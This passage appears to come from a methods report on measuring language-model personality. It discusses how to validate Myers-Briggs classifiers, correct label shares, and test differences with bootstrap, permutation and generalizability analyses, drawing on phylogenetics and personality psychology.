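Agreement between raters is weak evidence that they are right. Di Cursi and colleagues describe an earlier study of interviews with 102 people, in which ratings by GPT-4 and a smaller version of it correlated with each other at 0.50 or higher. The ratings' correlations with the people's own questionnaire scores were mostly around zero or negative, and the highest was 0.25, for agreeableness.

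Human experts can have the same problem. Štajner and Yenikent's two annotators also read short texts that people had written about their holidays. When both were confident about J or P, they agreed 78% of the time, but the letter they agreed on matched the writer's reported type in only 43% of those cases. They did better on E or I, always agreeing and matching the reported type 75% of the time. Some of the reported types may have been wrong, but errors in questionnaire results are also a problem for any classifier trained on them.

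Contreras compared the self-descriptions of 25 models with human ratings of their replies, and also tested more recent models as judges. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 together rated every reply, though no judge rated models from its own developer. The human raters covered 300 of the 2,500 replies. The judges partly agreed with the human raters. Across the 25 models, the two groups' average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.51, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness.

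Agreement among the judges varied widely by trait. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.82 for guardedness, 0.61 for verbosity and 0.31 for deference. Judges can also agree with one another and still differ from people, as they did on verbosity. That trait was meant to capture unrequested extras such as disclaimers and offers of further help, but part of what the judges agreed on was the length of the replies. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

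Contreras found another possible difference in responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user). The models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with the humans'. If this difference is real, a researcher who checked a questionnaire only against judge models would wrongly conclude that it worked. Contreras calls the result suggestive. The p-value was 0.042 before any correction for testing five traits, and an earlier version of the analysis overstated the finding because of a scoring error.

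### Checking a classifier

The first check is to remove type names from the training and test data, including plurals, Enneagram codes and other abbreviations that forum members use for parts of the theory. Deleting these terms is safer than replacing them with a visible symbol, which the classifier can use as a clue. Deleting the same number of random words from another copy of the data, as a control, shows whether the names themselves mattered. The results should include the AUC or the recall for each letter as well as the accuracy.

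The classifier also has to distinguish between writers who are known to differ. The 2024 study's comparison with eight celebrities was a poor test of this, because seven of them had the same top label for their posts. A better test would use tweets from people who have taken a personality questionnaire, with equal numbers on each side of every dimension. If the classifier cannot tell these groups apart, its label shares for a language model are little evidence of the model's personality.

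To test a classifier on machine-written text, a researcher can tell a model to write as an extravert or an introvert and check whether the classifier identifies the assigned trait. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) tested a classifier on text with assigned traits, giving it the same instructions as the human annotators so that their ratings could be compared. Detecting an assigned trait is easier than detecting a model's usual style, because a model told to be extraverted may exaggerate. Passing this test is therefore only a minimum requirement, though failing it would be a serious problem.

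Classifying neutral text can show whether a label comes from the topic or genre rather than the model. Song and colleagues could have done this with texts they already had, starting with the news summaries from their prompts. If those also came out as ESTJ, the Llama models' label for posts would probably reflect the news. They could also have classified sets of the human tweets that the models replied to. If sets written by dozens of different people mostly came out as INFJ, that label would probably be the classifier's default for tweets. However, the classifier was trained on sets that each came from one person, so mixed sets are unfamiliar input. Sets of a few hundred tweets, each from a single ordinary user, would make a cleaner comparison.

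A second classifier is most useful when it disagrees with the first, because then at least one of them must be wrong. Their agreement is more informative if they have different training data and come from different model families. Song and colleagues built their classifier from Llama 2, the same family as three of the four models they tested. Nobody has shown that this affected the labels, but it could have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when language models graded other models' answers, they marked wrong answers as correct if they had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the grader's provider.

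A second classifier may share some of the first one's errors even if it is very different. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with another kind of judge, called decision models, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for shared errors without needing correct answers, by counting contradictions that several models have in common. For instance, if two raters both say a set of texts scores above the midpoint on extraversion, and later both say it scores below, each has made at least one mistake. The count gives a minimum for the amount of shared error. It misses mistakes that the raters make consistently, such as always treating exclamation marks as a sign of extraversion.

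Human ratings of a random subsample can reveal these classifier errors, unless people make the same errors. The ratings measure how readers perceive the texts, which is probably the best available standard when a language model has no agreed personality score.

The choice of raters can greatly affect how well a model's ratings agree with people's. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports that one judge model's ratings of summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with crowdworkers'. A panel of three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did, so a weak judge was not the main cause of the low correlation. Researchers should therefore decide whose impression they want to measure before they collect ratings.

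Researchers also need enough human ratings to check a classifier. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 machine-written responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. Raters agree much less about personality. Contreras collected about three ratings per reply, and the reliability of their average was only 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the trait. To test whether the classifier is biased for a whole pool, a researcher can average over several hundred texts, which cancels much of the disagreement about single texts.

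### Correcting the label shares

If researchers know how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can sometimes correct for it. A *confusion matrix* records this by counting how often the classifier gives each label to people of each true type. Choong and Varathan's best classifier produced the following counts on the posts that still contained type names:

| True letter | Classified as J | Classified as P |
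|---|---|---|
| J | 2,587 | 830 |
| P | 752 | 4,468 |

The classifier labelled 75.7% of Js correctly and mislabelled 14.4% of Ps as J. If a fraction π of another group of people are Js, the fraction q that it labels J should be

q = 0.757π + 0.144(1 − π)

which rearranges to

π = (q − 0.144) / 0.613

If the classifier labels half of the group J, the corrected estimate is 58%.

The correction works even if the new group has a different mix of Js and Ps, as long as the classifier correctly identifies the same share of Js and the same share of Ps as before. That is a reasonable assumption for another random group from the same forum who write in the same way, but it fails when the type of text changes.

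Choong and Varathan's results without type names show how badly the correction can fail. Their accuracy and other scores for that version imply that the classifier recognised only about 51% of Js and mislabelled about 24% of Ps, though they do not give a confusion matrix. Suppose 60% of a new group are Js and none of them mention types. The classifier would label about 40% of the group J, and the old correction would change this to 42%, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that most of the group are Ps.

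Using the new error rates would recover the 60% but also magnify the sampling noise. The correction divides by the difference between the two rates, which has fallen from 0.61 to 0.27, so a one-point error in q becomes an error of nearly four points in π.

The correction formula is also unreliable for a single language model, because the error rates are averages over thousands of people. If 95% of a model's sets are classified as J, the formula gives an impossible corrected share of 131%. The classifier may be right about nearly all of one writer's sets and wrong about nearly all of another's, and the confusion matrix does not show which is true for this model.

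A correction is valid only if the classifier's errors are measured on the same kind of text, written by the same model. One way to measure them is to have the classifier score each text separately and ask people to rate a random sample from the same pool. Suppose the classifier's average extraversion score for the pool is 3.9 out of 5, and on a random sample of 300 texts it scores 0.4 points higher than people do on average. The corrected average is 3.5. If the difference between the classifier's score and the human rating has a standard deviation of 1 point across texts, and the texts are independent, the standard error of the correction is about 0.06.

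The researcher would have to measure the gap separately for posts and comments, because the classifier may misread one more than the other. Otherwise, a change in the classifier's error could look like a change in the model's personality.

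## Using label shares to state confidence and compare conditions

Suppose a researcher has corrected the classifier's errors as far as possible, and 76% of the sets from a model's comments still get a J. That share may not justify reporting 76% confidence that the model leans towards J. Evolutionary biologists, who use resampling to decide which branches of an evolutionary tree to trust, have argued about a similar reading since 1985.

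### Bootstrap support for evolutionary trees

To work out how species are related, biologists put the species' DNA in a table with one row per species and one column per site (a position in the DNA). A program then finds the tree that best fits the table. Biologists often want to know whether a particular *clade*, an ancestor and all its descendants, is real.

Felsenstein (1985), in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies*, proposed drawing columns from the data table at random with replacement until the new table is as wide as the original, building a tree from the new table, and repeating this many times. A clade's bootstrap support is the share of these trees that contain it. Felsenstein suggested treating support of 95% or more as statistically significant.

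A label share works much like Felsenstein's bootstrap, with texts in place of sites, a classifier in place of the tree-building program, and a label in place of the clade. The main difference is that Felsenstein's resamples have as many sites as the original data, while Song and colleagues drew sets of 50 texts from pools of thousands.

In 1993 the biologists David Hillis and James Bull argued that bootstrap support was biased downwards. In their simulations, where they knew the correct tree, clades with support above 70% were real more than 95% of the time. They warned that their conditions favoured accurate trees, but 70% became a common cutoff for strong support. Simmons and Norton (2014) counted 2,123 citations of the study, the large majority of them to justify this cutoff.

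The same apparent bias occurs with a single Myers-Briggs letter. Suppose the true mean of a model's scores is 1.5 standard errors on the J side of the threshold, and each resampled set is as large as the pool. The pool's mean will be on the J side in 93% of studies, but J's share will average only 86% across all studies, because the resampled sets' means vary around the pool's mean, which itself varies around the true mean.

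Efron, Halloran and Holmes (1996), in *Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees*, replied that this is not a bias. The two layers of noise add up only when someone compares the resamples with the truth, whereas the bootstrap compares them with the original estimate. A researcher has one pool and doesn't know the true mean. If every true mean was equally plausible beforehand, the model leans towards J in 93% of the cases where a pool gives J a 93% share. Efron and colleagues therefore consider the share a reasonable first measure of confidence. The 70% cutoff has no such general basis, since it depends on how many of the simulated clades were easy to identify.

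They accepted that the share can differ from the confidence level given by an ordinary hypothesis test. The two agree only if the border between two possible answers is straight. In one of their examples with a curved border, the share was 94.9% and the test's confidence level was 91.4%.

Efron and colleagues correct for the curve by taking some resamples whose trees lack the clade and mixing each one with the original data until the tree is about to change. They then draw new resamples from these borderline mixtures. If the border were straight, half of the new trees would contain the clade, so the size of the correction depends on how far the actual share is from half.

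One test of this correction used 11 species of malaria parasite. One clade appeared in 193 of 200 resampled trees, a share of 96.5%. Because about 54% of the borderline resamples contained that clade, the correction lowered its share to 94.2%, just below Felsenstein's cutoff. The correction raised another clade's share from 77.5% to 87.5%. A rough share needs 50 to 100 resamples, but a corrected one needs at least 2,000.

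*Bootstrap support is not first-order correct* (Susko, 2009) later showed that the share can differ from the test's confidence level even as a first approximation. The paper's examples suggest that the share is usually too low, mainly because more than two possible trees meet at each border.

For a single letter, a threshold on an average score is a straight border, so the share needs no correction. A full Myers-Briggs type is more like a tree, because several types meet where the thresholds cross. Suppose the pool mean is 1.5 standard errors from the threshold on all four dimensions and each resampled set is as large as the pool. Each letter then appears in 93% of sets, and the full type appears in 76% if the letters vary independently. A standard test of whether all four letters are right uses the result for the weakest letter, which here gives 93% confidence. The share of a full type can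 therefore be well below the confidence the data support, even with sets this large.

### High support for a wrong answer

Felsenstein also warned that the bootstrap can't correct a faulty method. Some tree-building methods are *inconsistent*, meaning they settle on the wrong tree as the data grow. Resampling shows only how much a method's results would vary with new data. Berry and Gascuel (1996), whom Holmes (2003) quotes in *Bootstrapping Phylogenetic Trees*, likewise write that bootstrapping "is not a test of how accurate your tree is".

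Holmes separates repeatability, the chance that another sample would produce the same clade, from accuracy, the chance that the clade is real. If a classifier scores all of a model's posts too far towards P, it is inconsistent in Felsenstein's sense, and adding posts makes the P label more repeatable without making it more accurate.

This became a practical problem once biologists could compare whole genomes. Thomson and Brown (2022), in *On the Need for New Measures of Phylogenomic Support*, argue that support is now close to 100% for almost every clade and mostly reflects dataset size. Their earlier work gave a probability of 1.0, on a related measure, that turtles are most closely related to alligators and crocodiles. Other studies placed turtles elsewhere, often with equally strong support. At most one of these placements can be right, so the errors must have a cause other than too little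 data.

A wrong answer can also get high support by chance. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *The asymptotic behavior of bootstrap support values in molecular phylogenetics* that when two competing models are equally right or equally wrong, support keeps fluctuating from one dataset to the next, however large the datasets are. Label shares fluctuate in the same way for a language model whose true mean is exactly on the threshold between J and P, if each resampled set is as large as the pool.

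### Converting a share into confidence

For a single letter, and a classifier that averages over texts, the share depends on the distance from the threshold multiplied by √m. Confidence that the model leans to that side depends on the same distance multiplied by the square root of the pool's effective sample size. A researcher can therefore convert one into the other:

z for confidence = z for the share × √(effective sample size / m)

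A share of 76% corresponds to a z of 0.71. With sets of 50 drawn from 4,500 independent texts, this is multiplied by √(4,500/50), or about 9.5, to give a z of 6.7. If the model had no lean, only about one pool in 100 billion would be that far on the J side. The table gives the confidence for other shares and pools, including the earlier pool of 450 prompts with ten replies each, which was equivalent to 818 independent texts.

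| Share of J in sets of 50 | Pool worth 50 texts | Pool worth 818 texts | Pool worth 4,500 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 58% | 68% |
| 55% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 85% | 99.2% |
| 76% | 76% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

The share equals the confidence only when the sets are as large as the effective sample size. Felsenstein similarly argued that if 50 correlated characteristics of a species carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, resamples of 30 would be more appropriate than resamples of 50, though researchers can't know the right number in advance.

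The conversion also magnifies noise from the draws. If J gets 60 out of 100 sets, its share over unlimited draws could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. For a pool of 4,500 independent texts, that range converts to confidence between 54% and over 99.99%, which is too wide to be useful. If the classifier returns scores, a better method is to divide the distance between the pool's mean score and the threshold by the standard error of that mean. Both methods give confidence about the classifier's scores, so a biased classifier can still lead to high confidence in the wrong label.

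Biologists have also developed a way to use small samples to estimate confidence in results from a large dataset. In *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships*, Sharma and Kumar (2025) draw small subsets of sites, resample each one repeatedly with replacement to the length of the full data, and calculate a clade's support separately for each subset. In a study of 37 rodent species and 1,245 genes, the ordinary bootstrap gave every clade at least 95% support. But for one disputed clade, about 44% of the subsets gave at least 95% support and more than 30% gave 5% or less.

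Sharma and Kumar attribute this split to differences between parts of the genome and recommend reporting the average over the subsets. In simulations where different genes had conflicting histories, fewer than 1% of wrong clades passed a 95% cutoff on this average.

Suppose a researcher repeats the calculation for J, taking subsets of 50 from the pool of 4,500 independent texts and resampling each back up to 4,500. About 70% of the subsets would give J a share of at least 95%, and 19% would give it 5% or less. The average would be 76%, the same as the original label share, while the median would be over 99.99%. The average therefore measures how often small samples agree, and the median reflects how much confidence the whole pool supports. Most subsets would give J either a very high or a very low share even though all the texts come from one source, so such a split alone would not be evidence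 that a model has two personalities.

### Why more sets are not more evidence

Researchers who compare two roles face a similar problem. Suppose J gets 50% of the sets of posts and 60% of the sets of comments. The usual test for two proportions divides the difference by its standard error, treating every set as a separate observation. With 100 sets per role, this gives

z = 0.10 / √(0.50 × 0.50/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 1.4

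which is not statistically significant. With 10,000 sets per role and the same shares, z is 14, which looks like overwhelming evidence. But the researcher has not collected a single new text.

The formula leaves out noise from the pools. With 4,500 independent texts in each role, this noise alone gives the difference a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. The correct z is therefore about 1.1 with 100 sets per role, and it never exceeds about 1.7 however many sets the researcher draws. If the pools have 450 prompts with ten replies to each and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 0.7.

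Researchers who use the usual test will often report differences that don't exist. The next table shows the percentage of studies in which the test would find a significant difference between two pools from the same model under identical conditions, when the true mean is exactly on the threshold. A valid test would do so in 5% of studies.

| Sets per pool | 4,500 independent texts per pool | 450 prompts × 10 replies (ρ = 0.5) |
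|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 92% |

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the related mistake of treating repeated answers from one model as if they came from separate participants. These answers are not independent in the way that different people's answers are, so treating them this way exaggerates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the sample size around independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of answers. Counting resampled sets is worse than counting answers, because the number of sets has no limit and the same text can appear in many of them.

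### Shuffling texts between conditions

A *permutation test* avoids this problem by checking how large a difference would arise if the condition had no effect. In that case, it wouldn't matter which texts came from which condition, so the researcher can shuffle the texts between conditions and measure the difference again.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use such a test to check whether changing a prompt changes a model's answers. They generate the same number of answers to each version of the prompt, then calculate how similar in meaning the answers to the original are to each other and to the answers to the changed version. They compare these two sets of similarities, shuffle the answers between versions, and repeat the calculation. They shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores because scores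 that share an answer are correlated.

Labels of overlapping sets are correlated for the same reason, so the researcher has to shuffle the texts and draw new sets each time. For label shares, the procedure is:

1. Choose a measure of distance between two label distributions before looking at the results.
2. Draw and classify B sets from each condition, and calculate the distance between the two distributions.
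3. Combine the texts from both conditions, then divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
4. Draw and classify B sets from each group, and calculate the distance again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 999.
6. Count how many shuffled distances are at least as large as the original one. Add 1 to this count, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

The result is the p-value. Adding 1 counts the original arrangement as one of the possible shuffles, so the p-value can never be zero. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.01.

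A simple distance between two conditions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their label shares. Suppose INFJ, INFP and ENFJ have shares of 48%, 45% and 7% in one role, and 80%, 12% and 8% in another. The differences are 32, 33 and 1 points, so the distance is 33 points. For a single letter, the distance is the difference in its share. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. Both measures give the same result whichever distribution comes first.

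The number of sets no longer affects the test's false positive rate, because noise from drawing the sets affects the shuffled distances as much as the original one. Drawing more sets only helps the test detect real differences. With 4,500 independent texts per role, shares of 50% and 60% would give a p-value of roughly 0.27 with 100 sets and about 0.09 with 10,000.

When the researcher shuffles the texts, related texts have to stay together. For example, if each prompt has ten replies, all ten move as a group. This works best when the groups are about the same size in both conditions.

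If both conditions use the same prompts, the researcher can instead swap the two conditions' replies to each prompt with 50% probability. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) uses this kind of test to compare people's opinions with simulated ones, reversing the sign of each pair's difference. The test detects a shift in the average well but can miss a change in spread, because it reduces each pair to a single difference.

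Pairing can make the comparison much more precise. If half the variation in scores comes from the prompts, and each prompt affects both conditions equally, pairing removes that half from the comparison. With one reply per prompt in each condition, this improves precision as much as doubling the number of texts.

Comparing models only on shared prompts is also fairer. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how consistently models described the structure of a prompt. Two models from the developer MiniMax had average scores of 0.96 and 0.70, but the gap came entirely from prompts that had results for only one of them. Both models scored 1.00 on each of the two prompts they shared.

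A paired test for a difference in either direction needs at least six prompts to give a p-value below 0.05. With three prompts, there are only eight ways to swap or not swap the replies, so the p-value can't be below 0.25.

With 999 shuffles and 100 sets per condition, the full procedure requires the classifier to read 10 million texts, counting repeats. If the classifier can score single texts, the researcher can reduce the computation by scoring each text once and using the difference between the two conditions' mean scores as the distance.

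Using sets that don't overlap is another way to keep the number of classifications low. If the texts are independent, the researcher can shuffle the labels of these sets instead of the texts, so two pools of 4,500 texts need only 180 classifications in total. The ordinary z formula is also valid here and gives about 1.4 for shares of 50% and 60%.

Testing many labels separately also makes false alarms more likely. Felsenstein noted that, on average, one test in 20 will pass a 95% cutoff by chance, and that biologists often choose which clade to discuss after seeing the tree. A study that tests four letters in four models makes 16 comparisons. If these were independent and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 56%. Testing one overall distance per model leaves only four comparisons, and a cutoff of 0.0125 for each keeps the overall chance of a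 false alarm at about 5%.

### Measuring the size of a difference

With enough texts, even a valid test will detect differences too small to matter. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. Slightly rewording the question, without changing its meaning, raised the share of "Yes" answers from 87.0% to 94.8%. With 168,700 answers to each version, the p-value for this difference was practically zero.

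A confidence interval for the difference in mean scores is more informative than a p-value alone. To get one, the researcher uses a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts in each condition. For each resample, the researcher recalculates the two means and records the difference. When the conditions share prompts, each resample should use the same draw of those prompts for both, to preserve the pairing.

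If a label's share is 50% in one condition and 60% in the other, using sets of 50 texts, the mean scores differ by only about 0.036 standard deviations of a single text's score. With 4,500 independent texts per condition, the 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.006 to 0.077. The researcher can't tell whether the conditions differ, but can conclude that any difference is probably below a tenth of a standard deviation. If the 4,500 texts are instead ten replies to each of 450 prompts, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to between −0.06 and 0.13.

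The same resampling can compare more than two models. Sarkar repeatedly drew a set of prompts, scored the same eight models on it, and ranked them again. The lowest-ranked model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, and the one above it kept its place in 86%. The top two each kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The original ranking therefore identified the worst model fairly reliably, but not the best.

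### A baseline from within each condition

A *split-half baseline* shows how far apart two label distributions can be when both come from the same condition. The researcher randomly divides the condition's pool into two halves, keeping replies to the same prompt together, then draws sets from each half and calculates the distance between the two label distributions. Repeating this with many random splits gives the typical distance within that condition.

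Suppose a pool has 4,500 independent texts and its mean is exactly on the threshold. If we split the pool randomly in half and draw 100 sets of 50 texts from each half, the two shares of J will typically differ by about nine points. A ten-point difference between posts and comments is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

A half contains fewer texts than the full pool, so its share has more sampling noise. The researcher should therefore also use halves when measuring the distance between conditions, for example by comparing half of the posts with half of the comments. If the distance between conditions is much larger than the distance within either one, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

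In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked the personality traits and values of eight open models in two ways, from questionnaire answers and from how likely each model was to produce particular replies to everyday queries. The average correlations between the two rankings were only 0.11 to 0.31. To check whether noisy questionnaires could explain this, they used a similar baseline, the correlation between questionnaires that measure the same things. It averaged 0.74 for values and 0.77 for the Big Five, so most of the disagreement must have another cause.

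The baseline varied greatly between models. For the larger Qwen 3 model, the two Big Five questionnaires correlated at only 0.21 with each other, so a low correlation between the questionnaires and the model's replies would have meant little. Researchers should therefore measure a baseline for every model they compare.

A baseline is also easier to interpret in score units than as a percentage of a study's total variance. In *Stable Personas* (2026), language models played people with different levels of ADHD characteristics. Differences between repeated conversations under identical conditions made up 6.8% of the total variance in the models' self-reports and 7.2% in observers' ratings. These percentages are small partly because the total includes differences between personas that the researchers deliberately made very different. With more similar personas, the same variation between conversations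 would be a larger percentage.

Splitting a pool measures noise from the texts but not the variation caused by harmless changes in the prompt. Acharyya and colleagues suggest a stricter baseline for yes-or-no answers. The researcher collects several wordings that should be equivalent, finds the share of "Yes" for each, and reports a difference only if the new prompt's share differs from the nearest of these shares by more than a chosen margin. This prevents many trivial findings but can also hide real ones, because each added wording makes it more likely that one of the estimated shares will be close to the new prompt's by chance.

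### How thresholds exaggerate small differences

Suppose a model's posts average 0.1 standard deviations on the P side of the threshold, and its comments average 0.1 on the J side. If the scores for both are normally distributed with the same spread, the distributions overlap by 92%, and a random comment has a higher J score than a random post only about 56% of the time. Yet with resampled sets of 50 texts, 24% of the post sets and 76% of the comment sets are labeled J, so the most common letter changes from P to J. With sets of 200, the shares would be 8% and 92%.

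Averaging and thresholding together produce this exaggeration. Averaging over a set cancels much of the variation between single texts, which makes the difference between the pools easier to detect. The threshold then turns each average into one of two letters, however close it was to the border. Efron and colleagues describe the same behaviour in evolutionary trees, where the result stays constant over a wide range of data and then jumps at a border.

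Away from the threshold, the opposite happens. All the pairs of pools below are 0.2 standard deviations apart, and every set has 50 texts.

| Pool means, measured from the threshold towards J | Shares of J | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 24% and 76% | 52 points |
| 0 and 0.2 | 50% and 92% | 42 points |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 76% and 98% | 22 points |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 98.3% and 99.98% | under 2 points |

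This affects the comparison between models and people in the 2024 study. A celebrity whose tweets were far from every threshold could have changed as much between posts and comments as a borderline model did and still kept the same label. Seven celebrities with constant top labels are therefore weak evidence that people's writing changes less than models' writing does. Comparing the mean scores in each role would have avoided this problem.

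ChatGPT's posts were close to the threshold between J and P, where small changes have the largest effect. In the earlier illustration, the shift between its posts and comments was 0.18 standard deviations. That would be almost nine standard errors if all the texts were independent, or about 2.5 if correlations within the ten topics reduced the comments to the equivalent of 193 independent texts. The change could therefore be real but too small to notice in single tweets.

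The Llama 2 results are harder to explain this way. For the two smaller models, all four letters of the top label changed between posts and comments. If the mean scores had moved by only 0.2 standard deviations on each dimension, each would have had to start and finish close to its threshold. Each top type would then have had a share of only about 33%, assuming the letters varied independently. If the top types instead had a hypothetical share of 80%, the mean scores would have had to move by at least 0.45 standard deviations on average across the four dimensions. The top types' shares therefore help to show whether a four-letter change reflects small or large shifts in the mean scores.

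Sampling noise is an even less likely explanation. With 4,500 independent texts and a true mean 0.05 standard deviations from the threshold, the pool's mean would fall on the wrong side in only about one in 2,500 studies. Noise could change all four letters only if the model's true means were almost exactly on all four thresholds. However, the four letters come from the same texts, so they should not count as four separate pieces of evidence. One change in the writing, such as from summarising news to replying warmly to someone's tweet, could move them all at once.

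## Testing stability across prompts, roles and time

Comparing a model's posts with its comments can show that it writes differently in two roles, but not which role is more typical of it or what it would do in a third. Resampling can't answer these questions because all the texts in a pool share the same role, style of prompt, model version and sampling settings. All 100 sets drawn from the pool could come out as ESTJ even if a different prompt, or next month's version of the model, would have produced INFP. To test the effect of such changes, a researcher has to make them and collect new pools.

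Which changes matter depends on what a disposition is. Psychologists have disagreed about this for decades, because people also behave differently in different situations.

### Three accounts of human dispositions

Since the 1920s, psychologists have tested whether the people who are friendliest or most honest in one situation are also the friendliest or most honest in others. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports that the correlations are typically low but above zero. Psychologists have offered several explanations of how people can still have lasting personalities.

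Seymour Epstein's answer was to average. For several kinds of response, Epstein (1979) showed that measurements become more reliable as researchers average over more occasions. The Spearman-Brown formula, from the early twentieth century, predicts this effect. If two single occasions correlate at r, two averages of k occasions each should correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If single occasions correlate at r = 0.2, averages of ten occasions correlate at 0.71 and averages of thirty at 0.88. In a related paper, Epstein argued that behaviour is often so specific to a situation that results from one situation tend not to generalise, however statistically significant they are.

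On this account, a model can have a disposition even if its personality label changes with role. ESTJ for posts and INFP for comments are only two observations, and a researcher needs to average over many more roles. The model has a disposition if its average score over one set of roles predicts its average over another.

*Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (Fleeson, 2001) describes traits as distributions of momentary behaviour. In three studies that followed people's everyday behaviour for two to three weeks, the typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every Big Five trait. But the centre of each person's distribution was almost perfectly stable, and people also differed consistently in how much their behaviour varied. For extraversion, this variability partly reflected how strongly someone reacted to the situation.

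A researcher who follows Fleeson would report the mean and spread of a model's scores over many contexts, then check whether both are the same in new contexts. Fleeson's results also weaken the contrast Song and colleagues drew between changeable models and consistent people. A celebrity whose tweets ranged from withdrawn to boisterous could still get the same letter for nearly every set of 50 tweets.

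Mischel and Shoda object that averaging treats the differences between situations as error. They compare it to studying only a city's climate. San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but knowing this does little to help predict tomorrow's weather. In their view, much of what is stable in a personality is a pattern of if-then relations, such as a child becoming aggressive if an adult gives a warning but not if another child comes over to play.

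Their evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. The observers recorded behaviour such as verbal aggression in five situations, including teasing by another child and praise from an adult. The researchers then measured how far each child's behaviour was from the average for that situation, which removed any pattern the children shared. If children differed only in their overall aggressiveness, the remaining variation across situations would be noise, and a child's profile in one sample of encounters would not, on average, resemble their profile in another.

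Mischel and Shoda illustrate the method with two children. The first child's profiles in two separate samples correlated at 0.89, and the second child's at 0.49. The first child was over two standard deviations more aggressive than average when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Two examples are too few to show how common such stable profiles are. The method works equally well for language models.

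Here are invented scores for one model in five contexts. Each score is the model's distance from the average of all models in that context, and the two columns come from different prompts.

| Context | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| News posts | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Replies to tweets | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Casual chat | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Selling a product | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Complaining as a customer | −0.4 | −0.4 |

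The two profiles correlate at 0.96, but a researcher who looked only at averages would see nothing unusual about this model, because the average is zero in both samples. If the pattern persists, the way the model changes with its role is part of its disposition.

There are too few 2024 labels for this analysis, because two profiles with only two contexts each will nearly always correlate at exactly 1 or −1. The three Llama models also changed in similar directions, and subtracting the average for each role would remove any part of the change that most models share.

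### Crossing contexts with models

All three accounts call for the same data, which is many contexts, several models, and at least two samples of texts from each. A context here is a combination of role, subject and task. In a *crossed* design, every model writes in every context:

1. List the contexts that the claim is meant to cover, and choose a varied sample of them.
2. Write several prompts for each context, and give the same prompts to every model.
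3. Score all the texts with one classifier.
4. Repeat the study on later dates, with some of the original prompts and some new ones of the same kinds.

Step 4 includes new prompts because a model given only the original ones might write nearly the same texts again, and its profile would then look stable even if it depended on the details of a few news stories. The observers at the summer camp likewise compared separate encounters of the same kind, not two recordings of one encounter. Repeating the original prompts helps detect changes in the model itself.

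Scores in the resulting data vary between texts for four reasons. Some models score higher than others on average, and V(model) is the variance from these differences. Some contexts raise or lower every model's score, which adds V(context). A context's effect also differs between models, which adds V(model by context). The remaining variance, V(residual), is among texts that one model writes in one context.

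For c contexts and m texts in each, the reliability of a model's mean score is

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model by context)/c + V(residual)/(c × m)]

Reliability is the expected correlation between the models' mean scores in this study and their mean scores in another study of the same size with different contexts. The formula assumes that the texts are independent, so ten replies to one prompt count for less than ten independent texts. Psychologists call this kind of ratio a generalizability coefficient. Mitchell (1979) discusses it alongside agreement between observers in *Interobserver Agreement, Reliability, and Generalizability of Data Collected in Observational Studies*, and concludes that high agreement is desirable but not enough on its own.

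Suppose the variances are 0.04 for models, 0.10 for model by context, and 1 for the residual. One context with 5,000 texts then gives a reliability of

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.10 + 0.0002) ≈ 0.29

while ten contexts with 50 texts each give

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.002) ≈ 0.77

The second study is far more reliable with a tenth of the texts. The next table gives other combinations.

| Contexts × texts in each | Total texts | Reliability |
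|---|---|---|
| 1 × 500 | 500 | 0.28 |
| 1 × 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.29 |
| 2 × 250 | 500 | 0.43 |
| 10 × 50 | 500 | 0.77 |
| 10 × 500 | 5,000 | 0.80 |
| 50 × 10 | 500 | 0.91 |

When all the texts come from one context, reliability cannot exceed 0.29, however many texts are sampled. Yet resampling makes the estimate look most stable in this case, because the mean of 5,000 independent texts has a standard error of only 0.014.

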